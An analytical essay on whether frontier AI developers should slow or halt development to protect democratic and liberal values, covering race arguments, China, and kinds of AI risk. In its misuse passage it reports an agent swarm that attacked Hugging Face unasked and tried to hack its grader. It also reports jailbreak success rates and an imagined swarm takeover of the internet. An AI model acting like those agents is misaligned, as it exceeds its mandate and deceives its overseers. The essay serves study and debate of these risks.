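# Should developers of transformative AI hold back to protect the values that motivate them?

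## What is being asked, and of whom

Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence believe that it could end political freedom, and they give that belief as a reason for building it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is one example. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, counted AI-assisted global totalitarianism among the main risks. Anthropic continues to build AI nonetheless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that stopping would be infeasible and undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", because the benefits are great, and because he believes that people can build AI safely. He added in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

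That reasoning is consistent as long as it seems possible to build AI safely. If that turned out to be impossible and an authoritarian state was about to build AI anyway, Anthropic would stop, according to Amodei, and the state would build it first.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how it wants its models to behave, acknowledges that the company's position is "peculiar" and describes the decision to build as "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones. The rival in that bet is a careless developer, quite possibly another American company, whereas the rival in Amodei's essay is an authoritarian state. A company could stay ahead of China's developers while letting an American competitor pass it, so the two worries don't justify the same amount of hurry.

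Anthropic, and anyone else with the same motive, can either build AI at full speed or exercise some degree of restraint. Restraint here means deliberately developing or using AI less, later or more slowly than one could. Its strongest form is abstention, or not building the technology at all.

### The technology and its dangers

Transformative AI is AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The term covers everything from that threshold up to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable models of its time.

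Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls the word a misleading stand-in for operational control. The word can also mislead because a perfectly aligned system does what its developers want even if that is bad for other people.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, for instance to design a biological weapon. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against its developers' intentions and that they cannot reliably correct. Vetting customers carefully helps against misuse but does very little about a system that misbehaves for an honest customer. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) at OpenAI, another frontier developer, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to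 *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, and they also tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

A dual-use technology can serve peaceful or harmful ends with little change. Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic withheld in April 2026, could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks that people had thought highly secure, according to Goldstein. Knowing about these vulnerabilities would help defenders fix them and attackers exploit them.

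### Who would be holding back

A private developer decides only about its own systems. It can decline to train a model, train it later, or keep a finished one off the market, but it cannot stop its competitors, which are close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei gave those figures while announcing that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. This is an example of pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. A company considering whether to hold back therefore has to work out what happens when one of several competitors drops out or delays.

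A government can make developers hold back. Goldstein recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, on national security grounds that it did not define. Governments are also customers, and Goldstein mentions reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. A government may also have motives of its own. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes a federal strategy that treats winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative. Winning the race overlaps with defending freedom, but a country could win and be less free afterwards.

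Governments can also negotiate with each other. This matters because Anthropic has argued that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. No company can arrange that alone. So far the US government has mostly left the matter to the companies. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

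Individual researchers and engineers have to decide too. Amodei recalls that years before Anthropic existed, he faced the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. A researcher can refuse a job, resign from one, or take it and argue from inside. The likely effect on the world is only part of that decision, since a chemist can refuse to work on nerve gas without having to prove that the refusal will prevent its production.

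The answers for the three actors can differ without contradiction. Someone might think that governments should halt every frontier developer, that a careful company should continue until they do, and that she would not work there herself.

### Liberal values and democratic values

People who say they build AI to protect "democracy" usually mean two sets of values. Liberal values are individual rights, legal limits on power, and room for people to live by different beliefs. Democratic values are government by elected and removable officials, with a public say over major decisions. The two can conflict, which is easy to forget because most rich democracies honour both most of the time.

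Suppose a party promises to have AI read every private message and watch every camera feed in the country, in order to catch criminals. It wins a fair election by a wide margin, and voters can throw it out at the next one. On democratic values alone there is little to object to. On liberal values there is a great deal, beginning with the rights of everyone who never consented to the watching. A company that refuses to supply the system defends liberal values by thwarting an elected government, and a company that supplies it does the reverse. (The government could later turn the system on the opposition, and then the democratic values would go as well. But the conflict is there before anyone does that.)

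In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley uses a smaller example, a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone wants to build. The Muslims ask for a mosque but probably won't get it, because most of their neighbours think it would serve a false religion. Masley calls this "homogenizing" democracy, in which a majority imposes its idea of the good life, and contrasts it with a "pluralist" kind that gives people control over how they are governed and stops them from overriding each other.

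Amodei appeals to both liberal and democratic values. The technology news site The Decoder reported his demand that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which is a liberal limit on what elected governments may do. In September he made a democratic claim, writing that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology. The two positions would conflict if society approved the cameras.

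They might also conflict over AI itself. Masley notes that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, while Americans also think AI is more likely to make society worse. Masley denies that dislike by a majority or a plurality is reason enough to ban a product that others want. But Masley also thinks citizens have a right to intervene against technology that would spread extremely powerful weapons, just as they may decide whether their neighbours can have nuclear weapons. So whether the public may block a frontier model depends largely on whether the model is more like a disliked product or a neighbour's nuclear weapon, and a developer who builds AI for the sake of democracy can't settle that just by appealing to democracy.

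### Three questions that run together

One question is whether building transformative AI endangers the values that motivate its developers. This question concerns the technology and whoever ends up controlling it, and the answer can be yes even if the builder is a democracy. Masley points out that ordinary people have political leverage partly because the economy needs their work. If AI does that work, powerful people have less reason to respect what voters want, even if nobody intended this.

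*Does abstaining endanger those values more?* The answer depends on what other developers and states would do if a developer held back. One can consistently answer yes to both questions, as Amodei does. In his September essay, he warned that not building may leave AI to authoritarian powers and that building too fast is reckless. The entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains an AI lead and then bargains from strength, also depends on a yes to this question.

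People who fear an authoritarian lead can still disagree about abstaining. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer to negotiate is serious. If talks failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing, he thinks development should resume, as slowly as it can without losing to China. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

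A company could be right that building transformative AI is dangerous and that abstaining is worse, and it would still be gambling with the freedom of people who never agreed to it. Calling the decision a "calculated bet" makes a claim about consequences, but doesn't establish that Anthropic has the authority to place the bet. The essay *The Enlightened Absolutists* similarly objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces Claude's constitution and can rewrite it at any time, with no one outside to check the company if it abandoned its principles.

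The problem with the obvious answer, letting the public decide through its institutions, is that they are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If a legislature takes years to decide and a developer takes months to train a model, the developer makes the decision first, regardless of who was entitled to make it.

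### The pace in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made it clearer in November 2026 how little time there may be. METR evaluates AI systems independently of their developers. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration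 over the next year. Lorica reports that the central estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not be speeding up as much.

The limit of this trend is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out what a doubling would imply about how near that is. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms, so if algorithms alone account for the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms require both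 researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, about four to nine times. Cotra guesses that today's speedup is nearer ten times, because the easy ideas are found first. A naive extrapolation from there reaches superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. A legislator deciding whether the company should slow down would have to do so without that evidence.

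## The case for building AI in order to protect democracy

Spelled out in full, the argument for building a dangerous technology in order to protect democracy has five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever abstains.
2. Whoever leads in it will gain great military and political power.
3. An authoritarian lead would be far worse for freedom than a democratic one.
4. A developer with good values can stay near the front and influence the others.
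5. That influence does more good than the developer does harm by speeding up the field.

Premises 1 to 3 concern countries. If they are true, democracies should try to stay ahead of authoritarian states, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should build anything, since other American companies could keep the United States ahead without it. Someone could accept all three and still think that Anthropic does more harm than good. Premises 4 and 5 give a particular company a reason to take part, and they would matter just as much if every frontier developer were American.

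### How the argument took shape

Americans began to worry about losing an AI race in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how companies soon used this worry to seek government money and oppose regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, described a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to American intelligence officials and said that OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.) One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of a California bill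 on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a stronger idea caught on among US officials, that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others for good. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length that June in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Altman followed in July with a newspaper article, which Ma (2024) quotes at length in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*. Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian states would use it to "cement and expand their power", and that "there is no third option".

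Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes the entente strategy. Tegmark (2024) quotes the main passage in *The Hopium Wars* in order to attack it. Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest than fighting a superior opponent. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

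The strategy has since changed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, still aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. But by September Amodei was asking companies to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with "scaling quickly". Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects. Amodei, who in 2024 wanted the lead mostly to bargain with autocracies, now also needs it to allow time for caution.

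### Whether China is racing

A Transformer article disputes that China is trying to win the race to AGI that Americans describe. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and is mostly about getting AI into ordinary industries. The five-year plan from March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would require. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the article, calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

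Some evidence suggests that China is competing to lead in AI, and the fact that companies profit from this claim doesn't make it false. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Senate testimony on behalf of Anthropic, quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in AI and to "firmly seize the initiative".

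Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to start racing once American progress had made the stakes obvious, and never claimed that they were already doing so. His prediction is easier to defend than that claim, but it is a problem for anyone who builds AI to stay ahead of China. If he is right, each American advance helps to create the Chinese competition that justifies the next advance.

### What a lead consists of

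Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks that talk of "leading in AI" is too vague to support much beyond that. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing, energy or getting AI into its institutions, and different countries can lead in different areas. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has more AI in its factories, hospitals and government offices. Bauschard thinks the lead that matters is a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other. If China could break into American weapons systems and the Americans could neither detect it nor recover, China would have a serious advantage regardless of whose models scored higher on benchmarks.

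Anthropic defines the competition as having four fronts: how capable a country's models are, how thoroughly its own economy and government adopt them, how widely the rest of the world uses them, and how well the country keeps its politics stable through the upheaval from AI. It considers model capability the most important, and warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line.

Much of the American advantage is in compute, the chips that train and run AI. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei's chips will supply 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet Chinese models have stayed close, with the best American systems "at least several months ahead" in May. Anthropic attributes this to talented researchers, smuggled chips, data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If that's right,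 a better American model also gives Chinese developers a better model to copy.

Even on Anthropic's account, a country can have the best model and still lose ground. In the bad scenario Anthropic imagines for 2028, American models are still a few months ahead, but China gains power by adopting slightly weaker models faster in its economy and armed forces and selling them cheaply abroad.

The remedies Anthropic proposes don't depend on faster training either. It wants the US government to close loopholes in chip export controls, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad. The first two would widen America's lead by holding China back, even if no American company trained its next model any sooner. That is an argument for export controls. The same facts support building only if America would fall behind when its developers slowed down, and how much they could slow down depends on how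 well the controls work.

### How a lead would become dominance

Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in military technology in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

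Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each calendar year would then be worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage over Iraq. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, by Amodei's estimate. At the same exchange rate this comes to roughly 5 to 10 years of military technology, which is a large advantage but perhaps not a Gulf War. (Aschenbrenner thinks that mere months could be decisive if AI improved very suddenly.)

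The coalition also had its tanks and missiles already, whereas a country with better AI would still have to manufacture what the AI designs. Bauschard notes that a better benchmark score doesn't produce any drones, because someone has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers. Figures from Chhabra, who wants America to lead, strengthen this objection. China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. In 2024 China added over ten times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States did. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories will multiply rapidly, but the leader would still have to stay ahead long enough to build them.

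A short lead in AI could more plausibly bring real power through cyberattacks, because they need no factories. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese developer had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been first to use its ability to find software vulnerabilities, including those in American infrastructure. A lead can also help defenders. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A lead of a few months in this field gives a large advantage to whoever uses it quickly, but that advantage shrinks greatly once the other side has patched its systems.

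A country that faces conquest can threaten nuclear retaliation, but superintelligence might overcome that deterrent. Aschenbrenner thinks it probably would, for instance by locating submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones or producing thousands of interceptors for every missile. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is less sure. He thinks AI might find the submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also thinks an attacker might use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country without creating a clear moment to retaliate. He grants that all of this may be infeasible but says the stakes are too high to rely on that. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it is weaker than Aschenbrenner's claim that there would be "no contest".

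Another objection is that countermeasures, such as drones against drones and cyberdefence against cyberattack, would restore the balance. Amodei replies that a country can only mount such defences if its AI is comparably powerful, and that it may not be able to catch up, because each generation of AI helps to design the next. Premise 2 depends heavily on this feedback loop, which could widen the gap between countries. Without the loop, a country with a one-year lead would hold its advantage in any given capability for only a year. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before gives the idea some support, since a six-month lead now contains as much progress as a year's lead used to. But the same loop would help a follower that had stolen the leader's model, which Aschenbrenner thinks China could do unless American companies improve their security.

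All of this assumes that the leading country controls its AI. Tegmark thinks it won't, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the competition a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either one finishes. Bauschard similarly accuses Amodei of treating AI as a possible runaway in one part of his September essay and as an obedient weapon of the Chinese state in another. That is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes says Chinese projects would run alignment risks and could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks". But the same passage describes American companies as "carefully preventing" those risks, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Amodei himself urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

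Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but China might act while that advantage was still forming. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late. Both predictions could come true, because China would have a reason to attack if it expected to fall hopelessly behind soon, and good reason not to once it had.

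### Whether an authoritarian lead would be worse

Dictators need other people to do the watching, arresting and shooting, and sometimes those people refuse. Amodei and Anthropic fear that AI will remove this limit. Aschenbrenner imagines an army and police force of robots, programmed to obey a single leader, so that neither a coup nor a popular uprising could succeed. Such a dictatorship could be permanent, unlike any before it. His argument for democracy, which doesn't depend on Americans being better people than anyone else, is that he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a society that can still correct its errors.

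Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* attacks this premise, arguing that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, while other countries should worry about whether it is aggressive. The article considers the United States far more aggressive than China, citing the Vietnam War, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars after 2001 and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president. It also criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, its rival sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. It adds that the word "entente" recalls the alliances that preceded the First World War.

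The distinction between repression and aggression is a good one, and people who talk about "authoritarian AI" often blur it. But the magazine's historical comparison is weak evidence of how China's leaders would behave with an advantage that no one could resist, because for most of that period America was much stronger than China and had more opportunities to use force abroad.

Amodei also replies that even if several powers had strong AI and none could defeat the others, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each might repress its own population more or less permanently. He wants to prevent this too, and he thinks the Chinese people would be the most likely victims.

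An American lead would not by itself help them, though. A government can watch and jail its own citizens with AI that is a year or two out of date, and China's already uses AI for censorship and to repress the Uyghurs. To change that, the coalition would have to use its lead to pressure these governments, and Amodei hopes it could contain autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses". This is the part of the entente strategy that China's leaders have most reason to fear, and the part most likely to set off the security dilemma.

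Amodei lists democracies with advanced AI second among those who might use it to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party but ahead of undemocratic countries with large data centres and ahead of AI companies, including his own. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. This is consistent with premise 3, which requires only that a democracy with such tools is much more likely to stay free than a dictatorship is to become free.

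Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. As of last year, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. In US government tests using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These are good reasons to worry about careless developers, but they have little to do with dictatorship, and the difference would vanish if Chinese companies adopted better safeguards.

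Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead should also make AI safer, because a country two years ahead of its rivals can spend six months on safety, which a country only two months ahead can't do. Tegmark agrees that a tight race is dangerous but thinks an American push for a lead virtually guarantees one, since China will respond in kind. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, a national lead doesn't give a company extra time for safety work when its American competitor is three months behind.

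### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to competition among companies is a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible practices put pressure on others to follow. He stresses that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once several have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure. Anthropic also publishes its safety methods, so that rivals can use them, and its analyses of risk, so that the public can better judge what all the companies are doing.

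This is likely to work best for practices that require little sacrifice from a rival. A company might well publish a safety policy to attract a good researcher, but it probably wouldn't keep a finished model off the market for six months.

The record mostly fits that. At the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had published all its work on looking inside models to see why they behave as they do, although the work had no commercial value for years. His main example of influence was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later added filters like its own against requests for help with bioweapons. GovAI's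 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies with such frameworks, which also served as a foundation for regulation.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of the policy, a promise to stop training if a model became too capable for the company to be certain of its safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, in which case Anthropic's influence would make them less cautious.

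In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach objects that similar frameworks at rival companies don't prove Anthropic's influence, since all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. The autumn of 2026 offers a better test, because Anthropic acted first and publicly. In September it promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR such access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. One of them will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with limited access and the right to disclose the limits publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

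Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreements but finds that they fall short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the accord it had signed with other companies at the White House, and didn't mention the pledge. So the copying was partial, and political pressure may have contributed to it. Premise 4 looks true in a modest form: a leading developer can get its rivals to adopt weaker versions of its practices, at least when doing so doesn't make them fall behind.

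Premise 5 is much harder to establish. Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy on balance. As evidence of restraint, he has said Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. But Dubach describes the Anthropic of 2026 as one of the most aggressive companies in scaling up AI. No one has measured how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because Anthropic exists, or how much safer its influence has made other companies' models.

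Amodei's own view of when extra time helps makes the premise harder to defend now than in Anthropic's early years. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, and studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, whatever Anthropic did to speed up the field in its early years brought the dangerous period forward without shortening it. Speeding up the field in 2026 would shorten the period itself, so Anthropic's influence on its rivals would have to make up for more added risk.

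## Which risks depend on who builds the system

The case for building assumes that an AI system is less dangerous when the right people build it, a view Amodei holds strongly. In November he argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Tegmark takes nearly the opposite view in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that both sides in a race to AGI lose, whoever gets there first, because nobody knows how to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

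Part of the disagreement is about which dangers matter most. A new AI system can lead to harm in at least five ways:

- its builder misuses it;
- its customers misuse it;
- someone steals or copies it;
- its builder loses control of it;
- its existence makes rivals hurry and take more risks themselves.

A builder with better intentions lowers some of these risks much more than others.

### Misuse by the builder and its customers

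The builder's own misuse depends on intentions more than anything else on the list does. A government that wants to silence its critics will use AI to do it, and a company with no such wish won't. According to Anthropic, the Chinese army already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A builder's politics can also affect what a model tells ordinary users. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models echoed inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. (The US government was also the judge of what counted as misleading.)

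Misuse by customers depends on the builder's safeguards. The best-known evidence is a comparison that Anthropic cites against Chinese developers, from an evaluation CAISI published in September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The jailbreak worked 94 per cent of the time on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, and 8 per cent of the time on the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely, on average, as agents based on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

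CAISI had a stake in the results, which the Commerce Secretary presented as showing that "American AI dominates". But a gap that wide is hard to attribute to bias.

The claim that the gap comes from the difference between dictatorship and democracy is easier to doubt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published the following July, reports more mixed results for a model from another Chinese company. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. No publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it. But it answered sensitive biological questions at a much higher rate than American models did, and it never refused the practical task of turning software flaws into working attacks. Z.ai and DeepSeek operate under the same government, so a difference in regime can't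 explain why GLM-5.2 was harder to jailbreak.

DeepSeek may be changing too. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December. The company will compare each new model with the strongest open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model matches the strongest open one in any of these areas, DeepSeek will test it without its outer filters and will need its ethics committee's approval before releasing it for download. The policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. Still, if DeepSeek follows the policy, its next models will be harder for customers to misuse, though the Communist Party will be as free to misuse them as before.

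GLM-5.2 and many other Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run the model on their own machines. CAISI notes that people who do this can remove the model's refusals altogether, so even a good result on jailbreak tests is little evidence of what a determined user could do. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, sees the spread of these models as a sign that safeguards controlled by developers are limited. An American company that released its weights would have the same problem, however good its intentions.

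Developers with weaker safeguards have so far also had weaker models. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes had Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did nothing to prevent the attempts. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, but on average it reached only step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

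This lag limits the harm for a while. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025. If the lag stays at about six months, a careful company's safeguards keep a dangerous ability from the public for about that long before people can download a rough equivalent. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix what the ability could exploit, as Firefox's developers did with Mythos Preview.

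### Theft and copying

A careful company's safeguards also don't protect anyone from copies of its model that other people run. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities to whoever trains on its outputs, and that developer decides which safeguards to add. Two Republican committee chairmen concluded in a November report for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They added that American firms were helping to supply the data on which Chinese developers train. The chairmen want tougher policies towards China, and "much" is vague, but Anthropic makes a similar claim. If they are right, some of the risk from Chinese models originated in American research.

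Stealing a model's weights would be much worse than using the model without permission, because the thief would have the whole system and could strip out its refusals. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, starting in early April, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) recounts that in the same month Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had reached the model through a supplier's systems, within days of its release to a few partners. If the report was accurate, people Anthropic hadn't chosen were able to use one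 of the most tightly restricted models in the world.

A developer's good intentions don't protect its model from theft, though a company that worries about misuse has more reason to spend money on security. A careful developer may even be a bigger target than a careless one. Spies have more to gain from stealing the best model in the world than one that is a year behind, and they don't need to steal a model that its developer gives away.

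### Pressure on rivals

Rivals react mostly to what a system can do, since they have few ways of checking what its builder intends. Anthropic released Mythos Preview cautiously, sharing it only with selected partners so that they could fix their software. Even so, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst whom Anthropic quotes wrote afterwards that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

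Anthropic accepts that this kind of pressure is dangerous. It warns that in a close race, companies in both countries would release models faster and skip prudent tests, and governments would avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. Its remedy is a large American lead, which Tegmark thinks would only intensify the race.

Amodei's "race to the top" counteracts this risk by spreading good practices, but a careful company at the frontier also speeds up its rivals. So this is the only risk on the list that a better-intentioned builder could plausibly make worse.

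### Whether anyone can keep control

Amodei thinks loss of control also depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can examine its inner workings, and whether they are willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

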